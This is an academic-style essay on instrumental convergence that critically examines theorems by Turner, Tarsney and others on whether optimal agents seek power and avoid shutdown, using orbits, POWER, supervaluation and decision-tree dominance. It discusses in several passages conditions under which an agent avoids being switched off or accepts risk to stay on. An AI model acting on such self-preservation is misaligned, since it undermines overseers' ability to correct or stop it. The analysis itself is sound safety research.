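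Nothing in the mathematics makes shutdown bad in itself. In the fruit example, having the cherry is as final as being off, and ending with something other than the cherry is also optimal under four of the six reward functions. Off differs from the cherry only in its position, because one move commits the agent to off while the other keeps both fruits available.

The Pac-Man case has the same structure. The "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game, so different deaths are different terminal states. Running into the nearby ghost leads to one of them, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of other endings available, including some later deaths. The corollary therefore supports the claim that the agent tends to avoid dying immediately.

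Turner and Tadepalli make these results quantitative. If there are k states in which the agent might be shut down and at least nk others in which it could settle, then within each orbit, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n times as many reward functions as shutting down. In the environment with the rooms, the agent can go straight to a shutdown state or settle in three other places, so the guarantee rises from half of each orbit to three-quarters. They also say that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

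### POWER and where it differs from optimality

So far we have counted how often an action is optimal. Whether the action also seeks power is a separate question, and Turner and colleagues answer it with a measure of how much control a state gives the agent. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^{*}_{R}(s, \gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

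Here V* is the value of the best policy from state s, and the average is over reward functions R drawn from a distribution 𝒟. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s. The fraction in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as the discount rate approaches 1.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off can only stay off, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent at the fork can take the better of two fruits, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. Going right therefore leads to more POWER than going left. These figures depend on the distribution, and a distribution that rewards only being off gives the off state the most POWER.

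Optimal agents sometimes pass up the states with the most POWER. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), written under the name Turner uses online, gives an example. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. The student can still go to college after trade school, so trade school keeps all three careers available, while college leaves only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the student should go straight to college two-thirds of the time, because trade school would be a detour.

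Turner and colleagues calculate POWER and the probability of optimality in an environment with this feature. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, and the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3. But the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average after reaching a state, while the probability of optimality measures how often going there is optimal, so a state can offer a great deal of control even if going there is suboptimal for most goals.

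The two measures agree at a simpler kind of fork, where the actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. For an agent that maximizes average reward, the action that leads to the larger set is then both optimal and POWER-seeking for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible, and shutdown is a clear example.

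POWER is also calculated as if the agent knew its environment perfectly. By this measure, we have the power to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference knowledge makes with a state from which the agent can reach three outcomes. Two of these outcomes each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, this state has POWER 3/4, while a neighbouring state with two easily found outcomes has 2/3. An agent that has not discovered the two rare actions can reliably reach only one outcome from the first state, so its effective power there is 1/2. For such agents, they define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows rather than the best possible policy.

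### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, to test how far the orbit argument extends. They ask whether an agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. They prove some of their answers and argue informally for others.

The first proof concerns an agent that maximizes the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000, where a reward function may assign any number to any screen. Some screens can appear only if the agent has left the room. Reward functions that favor leaving outnumber those that favor staying by a factor equal to the number of these screens divided by the number of other reachable screens, rounded down. The proof allows for agents that leave and come back. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate the factor, but they argue informally that it is very large because leaving gives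 access to many more rooms, scores and combinations of items.

A second proof uses a more realistic reward that depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, which gives three copies of finishing with only a key. The factor is therefore 3, so leaving wins for at least three-quarters of the orbit members that are not tied. This is far below the first factor because this reward has only four numbers to permute, instead of one for every screen.

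The claims about trained agents are less secure. The learning algorithm DQN scored zero in published experiments on this game, so it apparently never reached the first key. Changing the rewards for items cannot affect an agent that never obtains one, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that DQN is not retargetable away from the first room. They then argue that an algorithm able to explore the next three rooms would be retargetable, since swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it pursue the sword. They suggest that Go-Explore, which explores much better, is more retargetable still, and they speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. It seems plausible that a method must be able to find an outcome before we can direct it there, but the argument rests on a few cases.

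They also use the game to show how much the result depends on what we permute. The agent starts with five actions, and they suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the reward functions assign rewards to first actions, four times as many favour one of the other four actions as favour climbing down. If they assign rewards to where the agent ends up, most favour staying alive, and so climbing down. Both results are correct, but they apply to different sets of reward functions. Anyone who applies the theorems must therefore decide whether the agent's goal concerns its actions or their consequences.

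### Every orbit, but not every member

All these theorems prove that, for every reward function, most of the functions in its orbit favour the larger set, but not that all of them do. For example, the theorem guarantees that at least two-thirds of the orbit of (10, 5, 0) favours going right, even though (10, 5, 0) itself favours going left. Each orbit member counts once, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

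A theorem of this form settles a particular case only when that case is the only member of its orbit. Turner and colleagues also define orbits for probability distributions over reward functions, and a distribution that draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution is the only member of its orbit. An observer whose beliefs about the reward function follow such a distribution can conclude that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left. But the observer needs probabilities for the possible goals, and may have them when the goal is unknown but not when it is indeterminate.

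Two claims that each hold under most reward functions may not hold together under most of them, whereas supertrue claims, which hold under every admissible reward function, always hold together. In the orbit of (10, 5, 0), four of the six members make it optimal to avoid off, four to avoid the cherry and four to avoid the apple. Only two make it optimal to avoid both off and the cherry, and none makes it optimal to avoid all three, because the agent has to end up somewhere. Turner and colleagues similarly warn that most distributions may give one state less POWER than a second, and most may give the second less than a third, without most of them agreeing on the whole ranking.

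A majority can still carry over from one situation to another if it consists of the same reward functions each time. In an example from Turner's post, 99.99 per cent of the variants of a reward function rank every death state strictly below something the agent can achieve by staying alive. Each of those variants favours avoiding death throughout the environment, so the majority does not shrink as the agent moves around.

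## Why a majority does not become unanimity

It is tempting to combine the theorems with supervaluation in the following way:

1. In this environment, most members of every orbit make keeping options open the only optimal choice.
2. There is no fact about exactly which reward function is the agent's goal, but only a set U of admissible ones.
3. So keeping options open is the only optimal choice for the agent's goal.

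Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable decision-makers "tend to seek power", but they define this tendency across parameter settings and note that a retargetable procedure generally won't choose from the larger set under every parameter. Their wording may still encourage readers to infer that the result holds for every admissible reward function, because it sounds like a disposition that each such agent has. Part of the inference's appeal is also that an agent with no exact goal may seem to have no unusual goal either, so that whatever holds for a typical reward function should hold for it.

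The inference fails because premise 1 only limits how many reward functions favour shutdown. Conclusion 3 is supertrue only if U contains none of those functions, and premise 2 does not guarantee this.

An example from Thorstad shows that the count does not determine what an agent should do, even when its goal is exact. In the environment with the two rooms, he assigns a value of 3 to being shut down, 2 to each of two states in the left room, 1 to each of two states in the right room, and 0 to the remaining three states. These eight values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. For an agent that maximizes average reward, staying on is strictly better in 1,210 of the arrangements, shutting down is strictly better in 321, and the two tie in 149. Thorstad's agent should still shut down, because it maximizes its own values and not permutations of them. If its goal were indeterminate between all 1,680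 arrangements, the 321 exceptions would all be admissible, and any one of them would make conclusion 3 fail.

### Every outcome is best under some admissible function

The argument could still succeed if U left out all the exceptions. But U can't do this if it is permutation-closed, meaning that it contains the whole orbit of each of its members. We work out the proof here because the literatures on the theorems and on supervaluation have developed separately.

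Suppose that the agent can secure any outcome it likes and that only the final outcome counts. Let U be permutation-closed, and let u be a member of U with a unique best outcome b. Pick any other outcome x, and let φ be the permutation that swaps the rewards of x and b. Then

$$(\varphi \cdot u)(x) = u(b) > (\varphi \cdot u)(y) \quad \text{for every outcome } y \ne x,$$

because every outcome other than x now has a reward that u gave to something other than b. Since U is permutation-closed, it contains φ·u. So x is the only best outcome under an admissible reward function, and x can be off. For example, swapping off and cherry in (0, 10, 5) gives (10, 0, 5).

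Turner and colleagues mention what is perhaps the simplest case, a reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all others. Its orbit contains one such function for every state, including the shutdown state.

Suppose an agent can shut down in one step, and the shutdown state has a strictly higher reward than any other state. An agent that shuts down immediately collects the highest reward at every later step. Any other first move misses that reward at least once, so shutting down immediately is the only optimal choice at every discount rate above zero.

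These swaps also produce the majority. In the proof of theorem 3.6, they turn functions that favour off into functions that favour a fruit, and repeating a swap reverses it. To defeat unanimity, we need only one permutation that turns one function that favours a fruit into one that favours off. This is consistent with Turner and Tadepalli's remark that the larger set cannot be retargeted back to the smaller one, because their definition of simple retargetability requires a single permutation that works for every function. No permutation can turn all four functions that favour a fruit into functions that favour off, since only two functions favour off.

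A larger factor n doesn't make the majority unanimous. If there is one way of being off, n other outcomes and no equal rewards, being off has the highest reward in exactly 1/(n + 1) of the orbit, which is never zero. The number of exceptions grows with the number of outcomes, from 2 out of 6 with three outcomes in total to 362,880 out of 3,628,800 with ten.

The result also covers predictions unrelated to shutdown. Any prediction that the agent will end up in a given set of outcomes is indeterminate if the set contains some but not all of the possible outcomes, because some admissible function ranks an outcome inside the set first and another ranks an outcome outside it first. The agent doesn't even determinately prefer one outcome to another, because swapping the rewards of any two outcomes gives another admissible function that reverses the preference between them. This is the same symmetry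 that makes counting easy.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds a similar limit using probabilities. He draws an agent's utility function at random, with every permutation of a function equally likely. He calls a ranking of options weakly convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. One ranking places one set above another when it contains a relabelled copy of the other and something more. Tarsney proves that this ranking is only weakly convergent.

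In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is a relabelled copy of what going up gives, and the second is extra. Going up is still better whenever outcome 1 is better than outcome 2, and going down is better whenever the reverse holds. If the three utilities are all different, each direction is better under three of the six ways of assigning them to the outcomes, so the extra option does not produce even a strict majority here. Tarsney proves absolute convergence for a more demanding relation, but that proof relies on dominance, not relabelling.

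### Ties, and choices that ignore the goal

"It goes right" is never supertrue under a permutation-closed set, even if no admissible function has a unique best outcome. For any function in the set, swapping one of its best outcomes with off gives a function that is also in the set. Off is at least tied for best under that function, so going right is not the only optimal choice.

Ties can, however, make it supertrue that going right is one of the optimal choices. With the rewards 10, 10 and 0, for example, at least one fruit is always among the best outcomes. More generally, suppose that m outcomes count as being shut down and that k outcomes tie for best:

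- If k is at most m, some permutation gives all the best rewards to shutdown outcomes, and shutting down is the only optimal choice.
- If k is greater than m, at least one of the best outcomes always lies elsewhere, so staying on is always optimal.

If there is only one shutdown outcome, a two-way tie is enough. But every function in U must have such a tie, and it is hard to see why the facts about an agent would guarantee that.

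Under a uniform reward function, all outcomes tie, so every choice is optimal. Tarsney gives uniform functions zero probability, reasoning that a system with such a function has, in effect, no final goals. He notes that he could have assumed they are impossible, but that the weaker assumption is enough for his purposes. It would not be enough for supervaluation. A function with zero probability does not affect how likely an agent is to choose something, but it can still prevent a prediction from being supertrue if it is admissible. Anyone who thinks a uniform function is not a goal should therefore exclude it from U.

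Procedures that don't depend on rewards are another kind of exception. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that picks one of the three final outcomes at random. It ends up with a fruit two-thirds of the time under every reward function, so "it is more likely to end up with a fruit than off" is supertrue even if every reward function is admissible. Similarly, an agent that picks its first action at random in Montezuma's Revenge has a 4/5 chance of doing something other than climbing down, whatever the rewards. Both procedures are retargetable, but only trivially, because the definition places a requirement on parameters that favour the smaller set, and here there are none.

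This result is unanimous, but it gives no information about goals, because the agent's choice stays the same when we swap the rewards as in the proof. An agent that always chose off would give an equally unanimous result in the other direction.

Many procedures fall between random and optimal choice. One is to choose each outcome with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. A parameter called the temperature sets how random the choice is, with higher temperatures making it more random. Under (10, 5, 0), an agent using this procedure chooses off with a probability of 0.993 at temperature 1, but only about 0.35 at temperature 100. At the higher temperature, it is more likely to end up with a fruit under all six arrangements. Enough noise can therefore turn the majority into unanimity for a given orbit, but it also makes the agent less responsive to its goal, and multiplying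 all the rewards by 100 would bring the exceptions back.

### Combining predictions

Combining supertrue predictions always gives another supertrue prediction, but combining majority claims doesn't always give another majority claim. Under most members of the orbit of (10, 5, 0), the first outcome is not best, and the same holds for the second and the third. But these three claims are never all true together, because each member has a best outcome.

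This has the same structure as the lottery paradox, which *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) credits to Kyburg. Suppose we accept any statement that is at least 99.9 per cent probable. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, we then accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, but we also accept that one ticket will win. The paradox arises for any threshold below certainty, since we can always imagine a larger lottery. Similarly, if 1,000 outcomes have different rewards, each outcome is not the best in 99.9 per cent of the orbit.

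*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) points out that there is generally nothing paradoxical about a conjunction being less probable than each of its parts. Majority claims are likewise consistent as long as we keep the word "most" in them, but they can conflict if we drop it and treat each claim as a plain prediction about the same agent.

How many majority claims can we safely combine? If each of k claims holds in at least n/(n + 1) of an orbit, the exceptions to all of them together make up at most k/(n + 1) of it, so

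$$\text{share in which all } k \text{ claims hold} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With n = 500, five claims hold simultaneously in at least 99 per cent of the orbit, but the bound guarantees nothing for 501 claims. A large majority is therefore fairly reliable for a short list of predictions but not for a long one.

Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters, which explains why majority verdicts can be jointly inconsistent even when there are only three outcomes. Any two strict majorities share at least one voter, so some voter always agrees with both verdicts. Three majorities may have no voter in common. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) proves a general version of this. Majority voting on several issues is sure to respect a constraint linking them only if the constraint is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most two members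 each. The constraint "off is best, or the cherry is best, or the apple is best" is a clause with three members, so majority voting can violate it.

Chains of comparisons have a similar problem, because the members for which one comparison holds need not be the ones for which the next holds. This is why Turner and colleagues warn about ranking several states by POWER. Turner and Tadepalli prove a lemma that covers some chains. Suppose that f₁ exceeds f₂ for most parameters with factor n, that f₀ is at least f₁ under every parameter, and that f₂ is at least f₃ under every parameter. Then f₀ exceeds f₃ for most parameters, with the same factor n. We can thus extend a majority comparison at either end with unanimous comparisons without reducing n, but the lemma doesn't cover joining two majority comparisons.

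### Learning more about the goal

New facts about an agent can rule out reward functions that were previously admissible. Fine requires statements that are already definitely true or false to remain so when we make the language more precise. Supertrue predictions also stay true however much we narrow U, but a majority can reverse. The table starts with the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 and shows what happens when we learn how the agent ranks some of the outcomes.

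| What we know about the goal | Functions that favour right | Functions that favour left | "It goes right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 4 | 2 | indeterminate |
| off is better than the apple | 1 | 2 | indeterminate |
| off is better than the apple, and the cherry is better than off | 1 | 0 | supertrue |
| off is better than both fruits | 0 | 2 | superfalse |

Learning that off is better than the apple turns a majority for going right into a majority for going left. If we then learn that the cherry is better than off, every remaining reward function favors going right. Theorem 3.6 doesn't prevent the first reversal, because it requires the permuted functions to stay in the set under consideration. Swapping the values of off and the apple in (10, 5, 0) gives (0, 5, 10), which is no longer in the set because it ranks the apple above off.

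If a prediction holds under every admissible reward function (that is, if it is supertrue), an observer can therefore keep it as more facts come in, provided that the original set of functions was right. If it holds only under a majority of them, the observer has to recount the functions that still fit whenever new facts come in.

### Indeterminate power-seeking is not superfalse

This does not imply that the agent will let anyone switch it off. "It is not supertrue that the agent avoids shutdown" is much weaker than "It is supertrue that the agent does not avoid shutdown". The second requires every admissible function to favour or at least allow shutdown, but the swap that makes off uniquely best can also make the cherry uniquely best. Therefore, if U is permutation-closed and contains a function with a unique best outcome, "the agent goes right" is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

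The failure of the argument from a majority to unanimity does not support an assurance that the agent will accept shutdown. That assurance must also hold under every admissible reward function, and it fails under most of them. If there are ten outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and no two have equal rewards, it would become supertrue (true under every admissible function) that the agent avoids shutdown only if the facts ruled out all 362,880 rankings that put shutdown first. It would become superfalse only if they ruled out the other 3,265,920.

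We can't infer from these numbers which is easier to establish, because one fact can rule out any number of functions at once. If the agent determinately ranks even one attainable outcome above off, that rules out all 362,880 exceptions. It would rule out the majority instead if the agent determinately ranked off first, perhaps because its designers succeeded in making it want to switch off after finishing its work.

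## When more options are better under every goal

The swaps in the previous section make reward functions disagree about which way is better because going left and going right lead to different outcomes. If we add an off button at the fork, an agent that goes right can take the cherry, take the apple or still switch itself off. If only the final outcome counts, going left is worth R(off), and going right is worth the largest of R(cherry), R(apple) and R(off). The largest of the three is at least R(off), so going right is at least as good as going left however we assign the rewards.

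In this relation, called dominance, one set of options is at least as good as another under every reward function. A prediction based on dominance is supertrue for any set U of admissible functions, so an observer doesn't have to find out which functions belong in U. But the prediction is only that going right is one of the optimal choices, not that the agent will go right. Under (10, 5, 0), going left is just as good as going right and pressing the button.

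### Decision trees and attainable lotteries

Tarsney studies comparisons of this kind in finite decision trees. An agent starts at the root and follows branches to an outcome. At some nodes the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. There are at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, at every node where the agent chooses. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes, and 𝓛(t) is the set of all lotteries available from the root of tree t.

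With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. A corner is one outcome for certain, an edge contains the lotteries over two outcomes, and a point inside gives all three outcomes some chance. In the fruit example, going left leads to the corner for off. Going right without the button gives the agent the edge between cherry and apple, since it can randomize at the fork. Going right with the button gives the agent the whole triangle.

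Under a utility function u, a tree is worth the best expected utility that the agent can get from it:

$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} \mathbb{E}_l[u].$$

This assumes that the agent will keep maximizing the same utility function. Tarsney allows any assignment of utilities to final outcomes, whereas Turner and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes discounted or average reward.

As described in the previous section, Tarsney draws utility functions at random and grades convergence as weak (the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree), strict (more likely) or absolute (with probability 1). The draw must also give some probability to every region of utility functions that has positive volume. These grades describe probabilities, but Tarsney's proofs also let us work out what holds under every utility function.

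### Inclusion

Tree t gives at least as much power as tree t′ by inclusion if 𝓛(t) contains every lottery in 𝓛(t′). It gives more power if 𝓛(t) also contains other lotteries.

Tarsney states in proposition 1 that having at least as much power in this sense is weakly convergent, and that having more power is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The first claim follows from the definition of u(t), because the best lottery in 𝓛(t′) is also available in t.

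For the strict part, take a lottery l that is in 𝓛(t) but not in 𝓛(t′). Since the agent can mix its strategies, 𝓛(t′) has no dents or gaps, so we can draw a straight line (or, with more outcomes, a flat surface) with l on one side and all of 𝓛(t′) on the other. This line corresponds to a utility function under which l is better than everything in 𝓛(t′). The same is true under all sufficiently similar utility functions, which together have positive probability. Under every other function, t is at least as good as t′, and the agent breaks ties at random, so it is more likely to choose t overall.

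The relation isn't absolutely convergent because ties can have positive probability too. In the off-button example, if the three utilities are always different, off is best a third of the time. When off is best, the agent tosses a coin between left and right, so overall it goes right five times in six.

We also use the separating line to derive the converse here. If 𝓛(t′) contains a lottery that 𝓛(t) lacks, then some utility function makes t′ strictly better. Inclusion is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for dominance. An observer who knows nothing about which functions are admissible needs inclusion to establish dominance, and a relabelled copy of the missing lottery isn't enough. An observer who knows something about U may not need inclusion. For example, going right is better under both (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10) even without the button.

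### Interiority

Tarsney's second relation also rules out ties. Tree t gives more power than t′ by interiority if every lottery in 𝓛(t′) lies in the interior of 𝓛(t), so that 𝓛(t) extends beyond each of those lotteries in every direction.

For example, suppose that a robot buys fruit for a household, and the possible outcomes are that the household gets cherries, apples or pears. If the robot is off, somebody else picks a fruit at random, so each has a probability of 1/3. If the robot is on, it can raise the probability of any one fruit to 0.8 and leave the others at 0.1 each. The difference in value between being on and being off is then

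$$u(\text{on}) - u(\text{off}) = 0.7 \times (\text{highest utility} - \text{average utility}).$$

With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, for instance, being on is worth 8.5 and being off is worth 5. Being on is strictly better under every utility function except those that assign all three fruits the same utility.

The proof of proposition 2 is a general version of this. The best lottery in 𝓛(t′) lies in the interior of 𝓛(t), so the agent in t can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and still have an attainable lottery. If u isn't constant, such a pair of outcomes always exists, so t is strictly better than t′. Tarsney concludes that the relation is absolutely convergent, but the proof shows that it holds for every non-constant function, not just with probability 1. So no non-constant function, even one that the random draw would almost never produce, can stop the prediction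 from being supertrue.

Interiority also means that an agent will take risks to reach the better position. Suppose the robot can only stay on by accepting a probability p of ending up with its least favourite fruit. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, staying on is better as long as 8.5(1 − p) exceeds 5, which allows a risk of about 41 per cent. The robots that tolerate the least risk are those that like two fruits equally and dislike the third, and even they should accept a risk of 25 per cent. We can't predict this when t is better than t′ only by inclusion, because although some agents would take a risk to get t, others are indifferent between the two and would take none.

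This result seems to give a supertrue prediction that an agent will avoid being switched off, but only if the interiority condition holds, and that condition is very demanding. A lottery that gives some outcome no chance lies on an edge or corner of the triangle, so it can't be in the interior of any set of lotteries. Every lottery available in the weaker position must therefore give every outcome some chance.

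If being off is one of the outcomes, being off for certain is a corner, so no set of options has it in its interior. Under a utility function that ranks off first, nothing is strictly better than being off for certain. The robot's outcomes specified only which fruit the household got. If we also specify whether the robot is on, there are six outcomes, and switching it off makes three of them impossible. A robot that assigns 10 to every outcome in which it is off and 0 to the rest should switch itself off. The goals agreed earlier only because we had left out those that concern the robot's own operation.

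Tarsney argues that survival is typically superior by interiority to death, except when the lottery that follows the agent's death lies exactly on the boundary of what it could achieve alive. This exception always applies if the outcomes include whether the agent is still running, which people who design or use an agent may well want it to care about.

### Permuted inclusion

When we don't know an agent's goal, it seems natural to predict what it will do only from how wide its choice is, ignoring which particular outcomes it can bring about. Tarsney's third relation, permuted inclusion, does this by saying that tree t gives at least as much power as t′ if 𝓛(t) contains a relabelled copy of 𝓛(t′). The orbit theorems are based on the same idea.

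Proposition 3 states that permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. Since the random draw treats all outcomes alike, 𝓛(t′) and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better lottery, and adding further lotteries to the copy can't lower its value. But adding lotteries may not help either. In the counterexample from the previous section, going down offers a relabelled copy of the lottery from going up (down₁ below) and an extra lottery (down₂). The differences in expected utility are

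$$\text{up} - \text{down}_1 = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(u_1 - u_2), \qquad \text{up} - \text{down}_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(u_1 - u_2).$$

The extra lottery on the lower path beats going up only when outcome 2 is better than outcome 1. In that case the relabelled copy already beats going up, so the extra lottery never changes the agent's choice.

For the majority to be strict, an extra lottery has to win in some cases where the copy loses. If we replace the extra lottery with outcome 3 for certain, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, going down is better under four of the six arrangements rather than three. Tarsney proves that the majority is always strict under a fourth relation, permuted interiority, which requires a relabelled copy of 𝓛(t′) to lie in the interior of 𝓛(t).

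| Relation | 𝓛(t) must contain | Under every utility function | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 𝓛(t′) and more | t is at least as good | strict |
| Interiority | 𝓛(t′) in its interior | t is strictly better, unless the function is constant | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of 𝓛(t′) and more | no general result | weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of 𝓛(t′) in its interior | no general result | strict |

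The table shows that strict convergence does not determine whether a claim holds under every goal. Inclusion and permuted interiority both make an agent more likely than not to choose t, but only inclusion guarantees that no goal makes t the worse choice.

### Courses of action that no goal makes uniquely best

Turner and colleagues use a related idea to simplify their theorems. They call a visit distribution (the discounted time spent in each state) dominated if no reward function makes it strictly optimal at any discount rate.

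Their example is an environment with two rooms. In the right room, the agent can settle in either of two states or alternate between them forever. If the states have rewards of 10 and 5, alternating earns an average of 7.5, while settling in the better state earns 10. An average of two numbers is never higher than both, so alternating can tie for best but can't be the only optimal course. This is supertrue for any admissible set. In the left room, the agent can't settle in the upper state, so alternating is the only way to keep returning to it, and is uniquely best for an agent that values only that state. Whether a course is dominated therefore depends on what else the agent can do.

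Turner and colleagues prove that for every reward function, at least one undominated course is optimal. Therefore, if one position offers every undominated course that another offers, it is at least as good under every reward function, even if it lacks some of the other's dominated courses.

Shutdown is never dominated if the agent can be sure of reaching it. Another of their lemmas shows that if the agent can reach a state with certainty and stay there, doing so is strictly optimal in the long run under the reward function that gives 1 to that state and 0 to all others. This is the same obstacle as the corner of the triangle.

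They contrast their definition, which considers all reward functions, with an earlier one by Regan and Boutilier, who count a visit distribution as undominated if it is optimal for some reward function in a given set. If we take that set to be U, the earlier definition is closer to what we need for supervaluation. For example, off is undominated among all reward functions, but it isn't optimal under either (0, 10, 5) or (0, 5, 10), so an agent with only these two admissible functions determinately has no reason to choose it.

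### Giving up options for free

The result for inclusion requires that an agent in the better position can reproduce anything it could have had in the worse one, without giving anything up. Economists make a similar assumption, called free disposal, that people can throw away goods they don't want. Tarsney justifies the requirement for survival by noting that a living agent can choose to do nothing, and that with "a modicum of idealization" this has the same results as being dead.

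Even a short delay can break this assumption. Suppose that off gives a reward of 10 per step, everything else gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Going left is then worth 90, but going right and pressing the button is worth 81, because the agent reaches off one step later. Going right therefore no longer dominates going left. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that larger menus can also have drawbacks of their own, since they take longer to think through and other people may resent someone who has more options than they do.

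Gallow's deeper objection concerns what counts as the same result. An agent might have, for each possible outcome, an act that is certain to bring it about, and one further act that might lead to any of them. If the agent cares only about which outcome it gets, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the certain ones. But in what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, the description of an outcome includes the act that led to it. The agent may then prefer not to know what will happen, which can make the uncertain act uniquely best. Gallow proves that in every grand-world decision, each available act is uniquely best under infinitely many desires.

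If every description of an outcome includes how it came about, different acts never share an outcome. No act can then reproduce another's results, so inclusion between acts is impossible. Gallow thinks we should assess real agents this way, because an agent calculating the digits of π might prefer not to take time away from its calculations. That seems right if all we know is that the agent has some goal. But if the facts about an agent rule out any concern with how outcomes come about, we can use the coarser descriptions, and inclusion is possible again. Tarsney accepts that an aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence.

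### Free information

The same reasoning appears in a well-known result about evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If the agent observes evidence e before choosing an act a, then

$$\mathbb{E}_e\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e]\Bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

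The left-hand side is what the agent expects if it looks at the evidence first, and the right-hand side is what it expects otherwise. Whatever it sees, an agent that looks can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking. Tarsney therefore treats free information as a case of inclusion, since gathering it never removes a lottery from the agent's set.

The well-studied exceptions to Good's theorem also show where inclusion can fail. One arises when an agent can't ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents who have a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judge each policy by its worst expected value across the set. Free information can have negative value for these agents if they have to act on it, but never if they may act the same way whatever they observe.

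According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), the theorem also requires that the agent's acts don't affect how likely each state of the world is, and that the agent carries out its plans consistently over time. Gallow describes an agent for which these conditions fail. The agent wants only paperclips, and it will have a chance to hand over one paperclip. An infallible predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over, and none otherwise. Before this choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction.

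Suppose the agent judges each act by how glad it would be to learn that it had chosen that act. If it knows the prediction, it will keep its paperclip, since the 100 are either already there or not. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent gets nothing. If it gives up paperclips to remain ignorant, it will later hand over one more and end up with 100 − 91 = 9. The agent therefore does better by giving up paperclips to avoid free information. It would do better still to learn the prediction and hand over the paperclip anyway, keeping 99, but it can do this only if it can bind itself in advance. An option doesn't help an agent that won't carry it out, which was also the problem for the agent with an unsettled goal that would toss a coin at the fork.

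Other agents can also make extra options harmful. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games in which moving first is an advantage and seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver can see that the other has locked the steering wheel, she will swerve, so the other driver can gain by locking it. Deciding at the last moment not to look doesn't help her, because the other driver has already locked the wheel, expecting her to look. In Tarsney's terms, her ability to see has changed the probabilities in the rest of the tree, so her new set of lotteries no longer contains the old one.

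### The charge of triviality

Gallow argues that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. One example is defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any downsides. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena would also be useful in this sense if they had no downsides, but that is no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to have them.

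Tarsney agrees that his first two propositions are elementary, but gives two reasons why they still matter. First, they imply that an agent may be willing to give something up or take risks for a better position, and certainly will be if the position is better by interiority. Second, they cover several of the goals that people have called instrumentally convergent, including survival and information. He also points out that Gallow's definition depends on the agent's ends, whereas inclusion and interiority do not, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's exact goal can still check them from the decision tree alone.

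The comparison with candles seems fair for inclusion. A free candle adds a few lotteries to an agent's set, so accepting it is at least as good as refusing it under every goal, but the agent may not be willing to make any effort to get one. Interiority avoids this objection because every agent with a non-constant goal would give up something for the better position, but very few real choices satisfy it. For both conditions, the substantive question is whether an actual choice has the required structure, and the propositions don't establish that.

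Thorstad makes a related complaint about Turner and colleagues' definition of power. He argues that it is unsurprising that agents would try to be in a better position to achieve their goals, and that this is compatible with their wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. If a result holds under every goal, we can't use it to predict which of these an agent will do with its options.

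### Choices that no ranking settles

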